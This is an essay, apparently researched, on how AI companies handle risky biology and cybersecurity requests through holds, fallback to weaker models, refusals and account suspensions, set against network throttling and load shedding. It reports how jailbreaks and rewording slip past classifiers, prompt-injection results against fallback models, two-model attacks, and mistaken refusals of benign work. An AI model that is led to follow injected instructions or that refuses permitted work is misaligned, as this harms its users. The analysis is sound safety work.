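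But the test can't show how many of those mistakes came from the hold. It counted an answer as a refusal if a panel of models judged that it didn't really address the question, and Astra refuses more than Sol even without a monitor. In OpenAI's separate test of the models without their monitors, Astra wrongly refused about 2.2% of benign biology requests and Sol about 1.1%. The two tests used different questions, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how many refusals the monitor caused. The rate of mistaken refusals across all of Astra's traffic should also be much lower, since most people aren't asking about biology.

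### When every request gets a check

The hold can also apply to a whole account. OpenAI warned in June 2026 that the temporary checks that follow a run of risky-looking requests could cover everything a user sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. An engineer who had been testing for security flaws might then have to wait for help with an email.

These checks would end once the temporary period had run out and the account's recent activity no longer met OpenAI's criteria, but any new request that looked risky could extend them. A professional software tester could therefore stay under them for as long as she kept working. OpenAI also planned to count activity across its products, so work in Codex, its coding tool, could slow down a user's conversations in ChatGPT. Reporting a mistake would not lift the checks right away.

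A user who didn't want to wait could retry the request with Luna, which is faster but less capable on complex tasks. OpenAI promised not to switch users to Luna without telling them. Choosing Luna avoided the pause, but the two-tier monitor still checked the conversation. The engineer could wait for Sol's program, with some risk of getting nothing, or get a possibly worse one from Luna straight away.

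By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer described the account-level checks or the option to retry with Luna. It still warned that a check could delay an answer, which might then not appear. OpenAI may have changed the practice or just shortened the article. In November 2026, its developer guide still listed delaying answers as a step before blocking a user.

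Some people may still face a check on every message. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher complained that Astra paused for extra thought at every turn. The cause may have been an account-level check, but it could equally have been the ordinary monitor if every message was about biology.

With Astra, accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk may now get refusals as well as delays. OpenAI trained the model to follow stricter rules when the company turns them on, and under those rules it refuses most cybersecurity work that could be used for either attack or defence. The monitors also cover more of these users' activity.

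### Whether this counts as throttling

The hold slows the user down, but the check provides the protection. If OpenAI could run the same check in half the time, honest users would wait less and attackers would be no better off, because the check would still block the same answers. The virus throttle, by contrast, relies on the delay itself. If it released two new connections a second instead of one, a worm that kept under the limit could try twice as many machines.

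The offer of Luna also fits this reading, since a company that wanted to slow attackers down would not give them a button to skip the wait. OpenAI can offer Luna because it is less capable and the two-tier monitor still applies.

The hold is therefore closer to refusal than its gentle appearance suggests. The delay allows a better-informed choice between releasing the answer and blocking it.

How much a pause improves the decision depends on how much new evidence the second check provides. With the virus throttle, the delay itself provided evidence, since the queue either grew or drained. With OpenAI's hold, all the new evidence has to come from the safety reasoner's closer reading. That should help when a fast classifier has flagged a request because of an alarming topic or phrase. It helps much less with the hospital engineer, because an attacker would use the same words, and the missing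 fact is whether she is allowed to test that machine. Vetting her in advance would supply some of that information.

Account-level checks come closer to real throttling because the delays add up. If each check takes five seconds, someone who asks a single question waits five seconds, but an agent that calls the model 300 times waits 25 minutes. OpenAI expects serious help with a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of turns, so the checks would slow such an attack. But they would slow an honest coding job of the same length just as much, and the delay doesn't grow with suspicion as it did in pH, where each new anomaly doubled it.

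### Delay as a price

A service can also delay its output purely to make misuse harder, without reaching a verdict at the end. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), to stop people from copying a model by sending it many inputs and training their own model on the outputs. Other defences tried to detect the copiers or made the outputs less precise, which also made the service worse for honest users.

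Their service gave everyone the correct output, but each user's computer first had to solve a puzzle. It had to find, by trial and error, a piece of text that a scrambling function turned into a number starting with a certain count of zeros. In binary, each extra zero doubles the expected number of attempts, while the service needs only one step to check a solution. The service can therefore impose almost any amount of work on a user while doing very little itself. Engineers call this proof of work, and they had earlier proposed it to make sending spam email require more computation.

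Dziedzic and colleagues matched each puzzle's difficulty to how much the query revealed about the model's training data, so that honest users would not need as much computation per query as people copying the model. They estimated this with a group of models, each trained on a separate part of the data. The more these models disagree about an input, the more the output reveals. People who copy models tend to send unusual or borderline inputs, which are more useful for training the copy, so they get harder puzzles.

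In the experiments, this raised the computing work for attackers by up to 100 times, while ordinary users needed at most about twice as much as before. Doubling the work takes one extra zero in the puzzle, and multiplying it by 100 takes between six and seven. An honest user whose odd query was wrongly flagged waited longer but still got the right output.

This is throttling in the full sense, and it has the same weaknesses as the virus throttle. A copier whose queries look like everyone else's faces only the ordinary delay, as does anyone who needs only one answer. The burden is also uneven, since a puzzle that ties up a student's old laptop for a minute is trivial for an attacker with a room full of fast processors.

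No large AI service is publicly known to have adopted the scheme. Cost is one likely obstacle. Dziedzic and colleagues tested the scheme on models that sort small pictures into categories, which are cheap to train in groups. Training a group of large language models would be enormously expensive. AI companies are still concerned about copying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 that November, it strengthened its protections against "unauthorized distillation", the industry's term for training one model on another's answers without permission.

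## The case for a weaker answer: fallback to a less capable model

Unlike a pause, which delays an answer without changing its content, a fallback gives the user an answer with little delay but from a less capable model. Anthropic built its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 around this idea in June 2026, when it released the model as its most capable on general sale to date. OpenAI had tried something similar in its coding tool four months earlier.

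The argument for fallback is that most of the danger comes from abilities only the strongest model has. Anthropic worried about the "uplift" Fable 5 could give attackers, meaning help with causing serious harm that they couldn't have got elsewhere. Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, was already on sale. If the service passes attackers' requests to Opus 4.8, they get little that they couldn't have got by choosing that model themselves.

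An honest user who triggers the same classifier loses some quality but still gets an answer. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones a day. Refusing every flagged request would leave the legitimate ones unanswered. Under fallback, Opus 4.8 would answer most of them, which Anthropic calls "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

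Falling back to a weaker model works best if that model is much worse at dangerous tasks and nearly as good at everything else. According to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 found software flaws and turned them into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 24 tries with Opus 4.8 to have the same chance of success as one try with Fable 5. In practice, the weaker model may fail on the same flaw however many times the attacker tries.

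### From Fable to Opus

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* sets out the rules for Fable 5 and its September successor, Fable 5.1. Classifiers check every request for four things:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits or malware
- biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as virology and toxicology
- attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers or reasoning
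- a few specialised tasks in building frontier AI models, where Anthropic first planned to weaken answers secretly but gave up the plan within two days of a backlash, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts.

Suppose the hospital engineer asks Fable for her test program. The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files, search results and its memory, so an old exploit in one of her project files could trigger them even if her own message didn't. When a classifier fires, the service stops Fable and runs the same request on an Opus model in the same conversation. She sees a notice about the switch and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it.

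If the program fails to trigger the flaw, either the hospital's fix worked or Opus wrote a bad test. Because of that label, she knows to consider the second possibility.

The conversation then stays on Opus until she selects Fable again. If she switches back right away, her original request may well trigger the classifiers again, because it is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the request first. Opus also has its own safeguards, so she may still get a refusal.

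A user can turn off automatic switching in her settings. A flag then pauses the conversation, and she can either reword the request or send it to a weaker model herself. The pause only gives her time to decide and, unlike OpenAI's hold, involves no further check.

Anthropic also uses fallback on its Opus models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage cybersecurity check on Opus 5, with a probe followed by a second model. The table combines the Fable rules with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

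| Flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Building frontier AI models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model answers | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic considers Opus 5 safe enough to answer biology questions that Opus 5.5 is not allowed to answer, but not safe enough to handle the cybersecurity requests that go to Opus 4.8 instead. Whether a model is a safe fallback therefore depends on the field.

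Fable 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1 on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model and is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

### What developers receive

Companies that build their own products on Fable don't get automatic switching. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a flagged request comes back as a refusal, usually with a code for the category, unless the developer asked for fallback in that request. A developer might ask for it in ordinary messages but forget to include it in requests sent by the "retry" button. Users would then get an answer or a refusal depending on which button they pressed.

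If the classifier fires before Fable has written anything, the developer receives Opus's answer. If it fires partway through, the service keeps the text it has already sent, marks the break and has Opus continue from there. That marker doesn't appear on later turns that go straight to Opus, so Bricken and colleagues tell developers to check the usage record, which lists every model that worked on the answer.

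The service also fails to switch if Opus is overloaded or the developer has reached a usage limit. It then returns a refusal that names a model to try instead.

### Flagging harmless requests on purpose

A mistaken flag does less harm under fallback, so a company can tolerate more of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers flag anyway. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, so with a wide margin they reach requests that were unlikely to do harm, while the dangerous ones stay blocked. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model.

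Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led to a US government order and led Anthropic to withdraw the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the margin, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Fallback to Opus 4.8 would not have stopped an attacker from getting this particular exploit, since that model could write it too. Because the weaker model can also handle requests inside the margin, falling back to it does little to hinder either a legitimate user flagged by mistake or an attacker.

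At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That average can hide frequent fallbacks for a small group of users. If one user in 20 were a biologist who triggered the classifiers in every session, and nobody else did, the figure would still be 95%. Biologists were in roughly this position, because Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable "What is protein?" and got a weaker model.

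Anthropic accepted these mistakes because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable could now help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks.

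Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus. Honest and hostile work in these fields can look alike. For example, scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

The 85% figure covers all fallbacks, not just mistaken ones. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but didn't give a rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more than the old one did. If it misses few, most of the old fallbacks were for harmless questions.

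Cybersecurity followed in September with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Fable could now search source code for vulnerabilities, but paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) notes that requests for exploits still went to Opus 4.8, so the hospital engineer's request would too.

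### Rerouting in Codex

OpenAI introduced its version in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide to the company's coding tool Codex, explains the process. OpenAI trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords. Classifiers monitored the rest, and if one flagged a request, the service sent the whole request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. The service notified the user and logged which model had answered.

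After repeated flags, OpenAI could route all of an account's requests to the weaker model. The restriction lasted until OpenAI lifted it or the user got approval through its vetting programme. A run of mistaken flags could leave a programmer with the weaker model even for work unrelated to security.

GPT-5.2 was worse at coding in general and refused more security work, so some users got a refusal instead of a weaker answer. Users were reporting false flags by February. In April, one was flagged while tidying up the interface of his own program, and another while preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. Code that handles logins, cookies or network traffic was a common trigger.

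The guide advises programmers to state a defensive purpose in their requests and project files. But an attacker can make the same claim, so a classifier that gave it much weight would be easy to fool.

An identity is harder to fake. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the vetting programme on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Users who verified their identity would meet fewer obstacles but would still have to follow OpenAI's rules, such as those against stealing data or testing systems without permission. By April, vetted defenders could also apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security tasks.

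With GPT-5.6 that June, OpenAI turned to the holds and account-level checks described earlier. Fallback became optional, and users could retry with the weaker Luna model instead of waiting.

GPT-6 Astra's stricter rules for higher-risk accounts persist from one request to the next, as the rerouting of a whole account does. But the user can still use Astra for work outside cybersecurity, so a software tester under suspicion would get its full help with a spreadsheet.

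Falling back to GPT-5.2 protects against jailbreaks better than the stricter rules do, because no prompt can give GPT-5.2 skills it never had. Astra still has its hacking skills under the stricter rules, and a good enough jailbreak might get it to use them.

### When the weaker model is dangerous enough

In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks with its classifiers on. But the service blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, as it does for customers, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The result doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with the two models together.

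Anthropic ran some of its attack tests on Fable 5.1 with fallback switched on. These tests covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page for someone else's agent to follow. paddo reports the results from Anthropic's safety report. In a test with a strong attacker, the service passed 64% of requests to a weaker model, and every successful attack was on that weaker model. None of the 2,826 answers Fable wrote itself followed the attacker's instructions. In a separate test of agents that operate a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks happened after a fallback, 20 of them on Opus 4.8.

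The fact that Opus 4.8 is already on sale doesn't help in this case, because the user is the victim. She chose Fable, and the fallback switched her to a model that is easier to trick. An attacker might even plant suspicious text to force the switch, since the classifiers check everything the model reads.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Opus, though, because the classifiers send the weaker models the requests that look most dangerous. Those models probably faced the worst attacks, and Fable might have complied with some of them too. But Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A less capable model may do less damage when it helps an attacker, but it may also be more likely to help.

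An attacker can also combine two models. According to paddo, a team at Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests over 74 hours, and Fable 5.1 never produced a working exploit by itself. When the team added a second, weaker model, they succeeded four times. Fallback could divide the work similarly, with Fable doing the steps that look innocent and Opus doing the rest. If the switch happens mid-answer, Opus starts from what Fable has already written.

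### When the model changes during a task

Long tasks are more likely to trigger a fallback by mistake because each request is another chance for a false flag. With the earlier classifier, which wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand, a task of 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the mistakes are independent. Because the conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch, one mistake near the start can affect nearly the whole task.

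Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5, which says that 20.9% of the model's trials on Terminal-Bench switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete technical tasks through a command line. Despite these switches, Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on most coding tests. Evidently, many of the switched trials either still succeeded or would have failed anyway.

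The gap was wider on a later version of the test, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where an earlier, less precise set of cybersecurity classifiers intervened. paddo points out that the tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and mathematical proofs, not hacking. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of the gap.

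On two other tests, Anthropic scored a task as zero whenever the safeguards intervened. That fairly measures the performance lost for a user whose agent stops and doesn't resume, but it overstates the loss if Opus could have finished the task.

The switch can also cause technical problems. An agent acts by writing instructions for other software, such as a command to open a file. If the classifier fires while the agent is writing an instruction, the unfinished instruction is unreadable, and Bricken and colleagues tell developers to remove it before Opus continues. Developers must also remove Fable's stored reasoning, because leaving it in would make the next request fail. When several agents work together, only the one that triggered the classifier moves to Opus, so the group can continue with one agent running on a weaker model.

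### When experts get most of the flags

The people most likely to trigger a cybersecurity or biology classifier are those who work in these fields. They also tend to ask the hardest questions, where the weaker model does worst by comparison. A teenager who asks about protein loses almost nothing when Opus answers instead, but Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

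As with OpenAI's hold, reading the request more closely can't fully solve this, because the request often doesn't show who is asking. Vetting users helps, and Astra already completes most exploit requests from approved defenders but very few from other users. Anthropic had expanded both its Cyber Verification Program and its Life Sciences Verification Program by November 2026.

Vetting shows who someone is, but a verified employee can still misuse the access, and someone else can steal the account. Vetting also takes time and favours people with an employer to vouch for them. In September, paddo reported that the life sciences programme accepted only US organisations, which excluded a virologist in Nairobi even if her work was legitimate. Approved users may also be limited to an older model. That autumn, the cybersecurity programme offered Opus 5 with fewer restrictions but not the newer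 Opus 5.5.

Anthropic also gives defenders some of the strongest model's help without giving them access to the model itself. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a business customer's code for flaws. The customer gets the findings but can't ask Mythos for anything else. This would help the hospital engineer find flaws in the hospital's own software, but she would still need someone to write her test.

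## The case for refusing or cutting off

A service that never refuses anyone can end up serving nobody. Network engineers worked out why in the 1980s, when memory had become cheap enough for a network to queue packets instead of discarding them.

### A queue without limit

A switch passes packets from one network link to the next. Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, imagined switches with unlimited memory, which never have to discard a packet for lack of room. He showed that a network of two or more such switches will deliver nothing under lasting overload if they send packets in order of arrival.

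The argument depends on packets having a limited lifetime. In 1985, each internet packet carried a count of the seconds it had left, normally starting at 15. Every switch reduced the count by at least one and discarded the packet when the count reached zero.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 15 packets arrive each second and only ten can leave. The queue grows by five packets a second. After 30 seconds it holds 150, so a new packet must wait 15 seconds, its whole lifetime. Before long, the switch is discarding packets that expired in the queue and sending on those with one second left. The next switch subtracts at least one more second, which leaves zero, so it discards those too. The first link is busy all the time, yet no packet reaches its destination. A policer in the same place would discard five of every 15 packets on arrival, and the other ten would get through with most of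 their lifetime left.

This can happen even with finite memory, as long as it holds 15 seconds of traffic, which came to 420 kilobytes for a typical switch of the time. Nagle's experiment was less conclusive than his argument. He overloaded a slow line until 916 packets were waiting, but the TCP connection timed out before the packets were old enough to expire.

Networks now expire a packet after it has passed through a set number of switches, not after a set number of seconds, so packets no longer expire while queued. But the people and programs expecting a packet still stop waiting eventually, and if it arrives after that, it is as useless as if it had been lost.

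Nagle proposed a gentler remedy than policing, in which the switch gives each sender a separate queue and takes one packet from each in turn. A computer that floods the switch then mostly delays its own packets. If the switch runs out of memory, it discards packets from the longest queue. This method works only if the switch can tell senders apart. An attacker who used many false addresses would look like many senders and get a turn for each one.

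### Senders that ignore the signal

The congestion signals described earlier work because TCP senders slow down when they lose packets, but some programs don't slow down. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1999) calls their traffic unresponsive and simulates its effect on other traffic.

In one simulation, a TCP connection shared a link with three unresponsive streams, which then had to continue over a much narrower link. The TCP connection slowed down whenever it lost packets, but the other three kept sending at full speed, filling the shared link with packets that the network discarded at the narrow one. At high load, the shared link carried only 10% of the useful data it normally would. Giving each of the four its own turn, much as Nagle had proposed, raised this only to 35%, because three of the four turns went to streams whose packets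 mostly never arrived.

Floyd and Fall wanted routers to find and restrict streams that don't slow down enough when packets are lost. If packet loss quadruples, a TCP sender should roughly halve its rate. Under one test they suggested, a router would restrict a heavy stream if losses had more than quadrupled and the stream was still sending at 90% or more of its old rate. The router would lift the restriction once the stream had dropped to half the rate it was sending at when it was identified. They accepted that such tests could misidentify a well-behaved stream, so a cautious policy would only reduce an identified stream to the share that responsive streams get. A harsher policy would give it less, which would give people a stronger reason to write well-behaved programs but do more damage when the test was wrong.

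### Rejecting work early

Web services can fail in the way Nagle described. Programs that call a server usually wait a fixed time for the answer and then give up. Yanacek explains in *Using load shedding to avoid overload* that an overloaded server keeps working on requests after the callers have given up. Many callers then retry the request, so the server receives more work as it slows down. Retries also multiply along a chain of programs. If three programs in a chain each try a failing call three times, the service at the end gets 27 calls for one original request.

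Amazon handles overload with load shedding, which means rejecting excess requests immediately so that the accepted ones finish in time. A server that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 150 should turn 50 away. If it tries to serve all 150, it may finish almost none before the callers give up. Yanacek also recommends giving each request a deadline, dropping requests that miss it, and favouring requests that complete a job over those that start one.

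Rejection doesn't have to be the first step. Google's *Handling Overload* recommends an approach close to fallback, in which services first try a response that takes less work to produce, such as one from a slightly outdated copy of the data, and return an error only when they can't produce even that.

Amazon's cloud business had this problem itself in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a fault that cut off access to a database many other systems relied on. By the time engineers fixed it at 2:25 a.m., the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them, and it tried to renew them all. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, which slowed the next ones further. The system stayed stuck until engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting machines at 4:14. The restarts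 emptied the machines' queues, and by 5:28 every server was registered again.

Researchers call such failures metastable because the system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) went through hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* and found 21 likely cases, the longest of which lasted more than three days. Retries kept more than half of them going. Operators used load shedding to recover from over 55%, but the paper counts both throttling and dropping requests as load shedding, so its figures support admitting less work by either method. The argument for dropping requests in particular is that work already in the queue may no longer be worth doing.

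### What a refusal does that the others don't

Some of this applies directly to AI. When OpenAI holds back a whole answer until a check has finished, the model may take 20 seconds to write text that the service then throws away, like a packet that expires in Nagle's queue. A refusal based on the request alone takes one run of a much smaller classifier. A clear refusal also lets the requesting program stop trying, when it might otherwise time out and send the request again.

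But computing costs are a minor reason to refuse a request for a weapon. The main reason is that a refusal withholds the entire answer. Throttling and fallback never do that, and a hold does so only if it ends in a block. This matters most when a single answer is enough to cause the harm. Cutting off an answer partway leaves the user with what has already arrived, and stopping an agent halfway through a job carries its own risks. An honest user who is refused at least doesn't have to wait, as they would during a hold.

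A refusal depends on the classifier detecting the request, and it doesn't stop the user from trying again. OpenAI's monitor missed about one in five of the hard cybersecurity examples in its test. If every rewording had an independent one-in-five chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 67% chance of succeeding within five tries and 89% within ten. Real rewordings won't be independent, so these figures are probably too high, but each try gives the attacker another chance. Suspending the account limits the number of tries.

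### Suspension on OpenAI's API

Developers connect their own products to OpenAI's models through an interface known as an API. OpenAI suspends API customers whose traffic looks suspicious too often, though it doesn't publish the thresholds. OpenAI introduced its rules for biology and chemistry with GPT-5, and OpenAI has separate ones for its most capable cybersecurity models:

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
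|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | An organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests | Suspicious activity passes a threshold |
| What happens first | An error and a warning email | Temporary loss of access to the models concerned |
| What the seven days mean | The usual time the customer has to stop the requests before losing access | The length of the suspension, unless support ends it earlier |
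| If the developer identifies each user | OpenAI can block one user but cannot currently reverse the block | OpenAI can suspend one user, after human review and warnings |

The biology procedure resembles Floyd and Fall's test because OpenAI sends a signal first and cuts off customers who ignore it. In cybersecurity, access can stop as soon as traffic passes the threshold. Requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy", which at least lets the developer's program tell a suspension from a breakdown.

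Suppose the hospital buys a security tool from a small software company, which has 300 other customers and sends every customer's requests to OpenAI through one account. One customer starts using the tool to attack other people's computers. All this traffic appears to OpenAI to come from the software company. If OpenAI suspends the company, the hospital engineer and everyone else who uses the tool lose access for up to a week.

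The developer can prevent this by attaching a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each user, to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends scrambling the username or email address into a code, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI can then act against the attacker alone. OpenAI doesn't require identifiers, so a developer who hasn't heard of them may learn about them only when the whole product stops working. Developers also have to send the identifier separately to each of OpenAI's interfaces. If the security tool sent it with text requests but not voice requests, an attacker could use voice to avoid being identified.

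Nagle's problem of false addresses also arises here. An attacker who can open a new account with the software company gets a new identifier, and OpenAI tells developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. For people who try a product without logging in, OpenAI suggests using a session code as the identifier. That keeps one visitor's misuse from counting against another's session, but it will hardly stop someone who can start a new session.

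An attacker could also exploit a shared account to shut down the software company's product, by signing up and sending suspicious requests until OpenAI suspended the account. Login lockouts have the same weakness, because an attacker can lock out a user by repeatedly entering the wrong password.

### Antigravity, February 2026

Google's suspensions in February 2026 involved both overload and suspected abuse. The suspended customers subscribed to Google's Gemini models or its AI coding tool, Antigravity, and some paid $250 a month. Many had connected their subscriptions to OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents on the user's own computer. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* explains that this gave their agents access to Gemini at a subsidised price meant for Google's own products.

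PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users started getting errors instead of answers from about 12 to 14 February, with no warning and no obvious way to appeal. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote that a massive increase in "malicious usage" had "tremendously degraded the quality of service" and that Google needed to shut off the users responsible quickly. In a follow-up, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported his explanation that Google had targeted accounts whose activity came mostly, often more than 90%, from outside Antigravity.

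"Malicious" is a strong word for paying customers who were running agents on a plan that didn't allow it. If the problem was load, Google could have capped each account's usage so that heavy users didn't slow the service for others. But a cap would still have let people use OpenClaw on the service, which Google's terms didn't permit at any level of usage. Google may also have had a commercial motive, since VentureBeat notes that OpenClaw had OpenAI's financial backing.

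The 90% figure also doesn't measure load on the service. Someone who sent only a dozen requests, all through OpenClaw, would score 100% while adding almost no load. In a thread on Google's developer forum called *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one subscriber reported being suspended after using a similar tool, OpenCode, for a single day. Another had been in contact with customer support for almost a week, and support had only asked for screenshots.

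Reports differ on how much access people lost. In its first report, PiunikaWeb said users had lost their entire Google accounts, including YouTube. Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut off access only to Antigravity. Digital Watch says some users reported temporary trouble with Gmail and Google's office software.

On 27 February, Google restored everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools, named the tools it did not allow and promised clear steps for regaining access in future. It could have published that list before restricting anyone. Business Today's *Google restricts Antigravity users tied to suspicious OpenClaw behaviour* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, called the suspensions "draconian" and offered to remove support for Antigravity. He added that Anthropic contacted him when it had a problem with his software. A warning to him and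 to the users might have removed much of the load within days, though perhaps not as fast as Google wanted.

### Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic had to cut off far more people that summer. It released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, at 5:21 that Friday afternoon the company received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

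The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Guessing from location would have let in foreigners in Chicago and shut out Americans in Paris. So Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans the order didn't cover. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

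Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners had ever been able to use, came back first. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

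The suspension may not have prevented much harm. It followed the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, but Anthropic says much weaker models that remained on sale could write the same exploit. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because the finding had cost it almost three weeks of sales. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. A company could then save its most drastic responses for the worst ones. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on how much it adds to existing tools.

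A cut-off can't be narrower than the smallest group the provider can pick out. OpenAI can cut off one user if the developer has labelled its users, and otherwise has to cut off the whole organisation. Google could pick out accounts that used outside tools, but its measure didn't distinguish heavy users from light ones. Anthropic couldn't pick out foreigners, so everyone lost access to the model.

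Better identification would make cut-offs narrower, but companies would have to collect more personal information. To comply with the June order more precisely, Anthropic would have had to collect proof of nationality from its users beforehand, and few people would want to upload a passport for routine tasks. A company also can't know in advance which facts about its users it will need. It can avoid some of these problems by choosing its users before giving them access, as with Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked for something similar in June, when it wanted OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. This approach spares people a sudden loss of access, mainly because most of them never get access.

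### Honest users and their appeals

One objection to hard stops is that they fall mostly on honest people, because most flags are false. When Amazon's engineers reject requests to protect overloaded servers, they try to reject none wrongly. They have a fair chance of succeeding because they can measure whether a server was really too busy. An AI company has no comparable way to measure whether a flagged user, such as a hospital engineer, meant well.

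Anthropic replies that it can release a strong model to the public only because of strict blocking. It knew that Fable 5's wide safety margin would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted this "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available". If the realistic alternative was to limit the model to a few trusted partners, a biologist who got no help from Fable on virology still gained its help with everything else. The argument is weaker if a more precise classifier was only weeks or months away, as it was for biology.

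Defenders of suspension can add that it depends on repeated flags. This protects the general public very well, but it does little for specialists whose legitimate work is often flagged. Suppose a company suspends anyone with five flags in a day, and its classifier wrongly flags one ordinary request in a thousand. If the mistakes are independent, someone who sends 100 ordinary requests in a day has about a one in 14 million chance of being suspended. For a professional software tester who sends the same number, but whose requests each have a one in ten chance of being flagged, the chance is about 98%.

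Specialists therefore need a way to get approval in advance or to appeal afterwards. OpenAI lets individual security workers apply for its Daybreak programme, and its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists identity verification and hardware security keys among the things to check. Approval covers only a particular person or organisation, model and product, so an engineer approved for one product may still be blocked in another. Biologists may have fewer options. The diabetes researcher who complained on OpenAI's forum about pauses at every turn also wrote, in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, that the restrictions affected half their work and that individuals couldn't apply for trusted access.

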